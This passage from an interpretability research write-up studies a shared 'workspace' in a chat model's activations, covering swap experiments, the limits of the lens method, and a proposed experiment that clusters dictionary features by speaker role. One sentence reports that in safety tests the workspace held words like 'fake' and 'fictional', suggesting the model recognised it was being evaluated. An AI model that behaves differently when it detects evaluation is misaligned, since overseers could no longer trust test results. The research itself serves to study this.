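Swaps like the one for the spider worked on 70% of two-step questions. Swaps like the one for France, which test whether many computations use the same direction, were less reliable, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present.

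The best evidence that the workspace has a special role comes from splitting other representations into the parts inside and outside it. The researchers did this with probes for the unspoken step in two-step questions. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it held only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the workspace from changing in response.

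These tests use countries, animals, numbers and languages, not facts about users. The evidence on users comes from comparing the model with its base version. After chat training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the workspace while the model is still reading the user's message. This agrees with the Tylenol experiment, in which the "terrified" vector rose during a cheerful user's message. But these are the Assistant's reactions, and they don't show how the network represents the user. In safety tests, the workspace also sometimes held words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest the model recognised it was being evaluated.

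The lens is poorly suited to finding who has an emotion. Each direction stands for a single token, so "upset" could appear in the workspace without showing whether the user or the Assistant is upset. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the single-token limit and describe extensions for longer phrases, but a phrase would still have to be linked to the right speaker.

This workspace is a general-purpose store that the Assistant uses, and it holds concepts as varied as spiders and the capital of China. That distinguishes it from the small core in the third candidate answer, although it is also small, influences much of the network, and is moved towards the Assistant's point of view by chat training. The workspace could also distort a graph of causal influence. If a feature for the user's distress writes to the workspace, that feature may appear connected to everything that reads from the workspace.

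### The missing experiment

A direct test would cluster all the features in a chat model's dictionary, using dialogues in which the speakers' roles vary independently of what they say. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B would be a good choice because researchers have already found directions in it for praise, agreement and addressing a person. They could check whether the features that match those directions fall into one group.

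The dictionaries would need training on equal amounts of chat and ordinary text, at several layers and sizes, with at least five random seeds and no penalty for features that are active often. Size matters because, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept usually had its own feature only if it occurred at least about once every N tokens, where N is the number of live features in the dictionary. A dictionary with 65,000 live features would probably miss a concept that occurs once in 200,000 tokens, so the training text should contain plenty of flattery, distress and expertise.

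Each test dialogue would appear in four versions with the same lines:

- a user and the Assistant in the chat format
- a visitor and a librarian, with their names in place of the chat format's speaker labels
- the visitor and the librarian in a plain transcript
- the visitor and the librarian in a short story.

Half of the dialogues should start out as conversations between two people, so that the wording doesn't always suit an AI. In some dialogues, the Assistant should ask the questions and the user should answer them. Subject, emotion and flattery should vary independently.

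To remove the effect of position, the researchers would sort tokens into classes by subject and type of position, such as turn boundary or ordinary word. Suppose class *s* has Nₛ tokens, and features *i* and *j* are active on shares pᵢₛ and pⱼₛ of them. The expected number of coincidences is then

E = Σₛ Nₛ pᵢₛ pⱼₛ

and the strength of the link, given an observed number O, is

z = (O − E) / √(Σₛ Nₛ pᵢₛ(1 − pᵢₛ) pⱼₛ(1 − pⱼₛ))

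For the two turn-boundary features described earlier, O and E are both 5,000 in a million tokens, so the link disappears. Real links would still be detectable with enough text. Two features that are each active at 1% of boundaries should coincide by chance 100 times in a million boundaries, or about 50 million tokens of text. If they coincided 200 times, *z* would be about 10, above the threshold of 8 that Shilov and colleagues used for neurons.

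The clustering method should let a feature belong to more than one group, since a distress feature might belong with both dialogue and fiction. Groups for cooking, French and Python code would show how tight an ordinary group is. The researchers would then remove whole groups as well as single features, and compare the effects with those of removing a cooking group of the same size. They should also trace influence through attention, which the original attribution graphs leave out, using the French and Python groups for comparison.

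| Answer it would favour | Grouping in chats | Same lines between two people | Effect of removing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated subsystem | Features for the user, the Assistant, flattery and emotion form one group, tighter than the cooking group | The group is mostly inactive | Changes how the model treats users but hardly affects its stories |
| Scattered general-purpose features | These features join groups for their subject or tone | The groups stay the same | Changes chats and stories alike |
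| Small core that draws on general features | The same few features group together, and the rest join their subject | Only the few features change | Shifts many general features, while removing those hardly affects the core |

The first or third row would count only if the group covered much the same space with every seed and at every dictionary size. A tight group that was equally active for the librarian and the visitor would fit none of the rows. It would mean that the network has a coherent unit for conversation that isn't specific to humans and AIs. Neither the dialogue group in Gemma 2 2B nor the emotion probes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rule this out.
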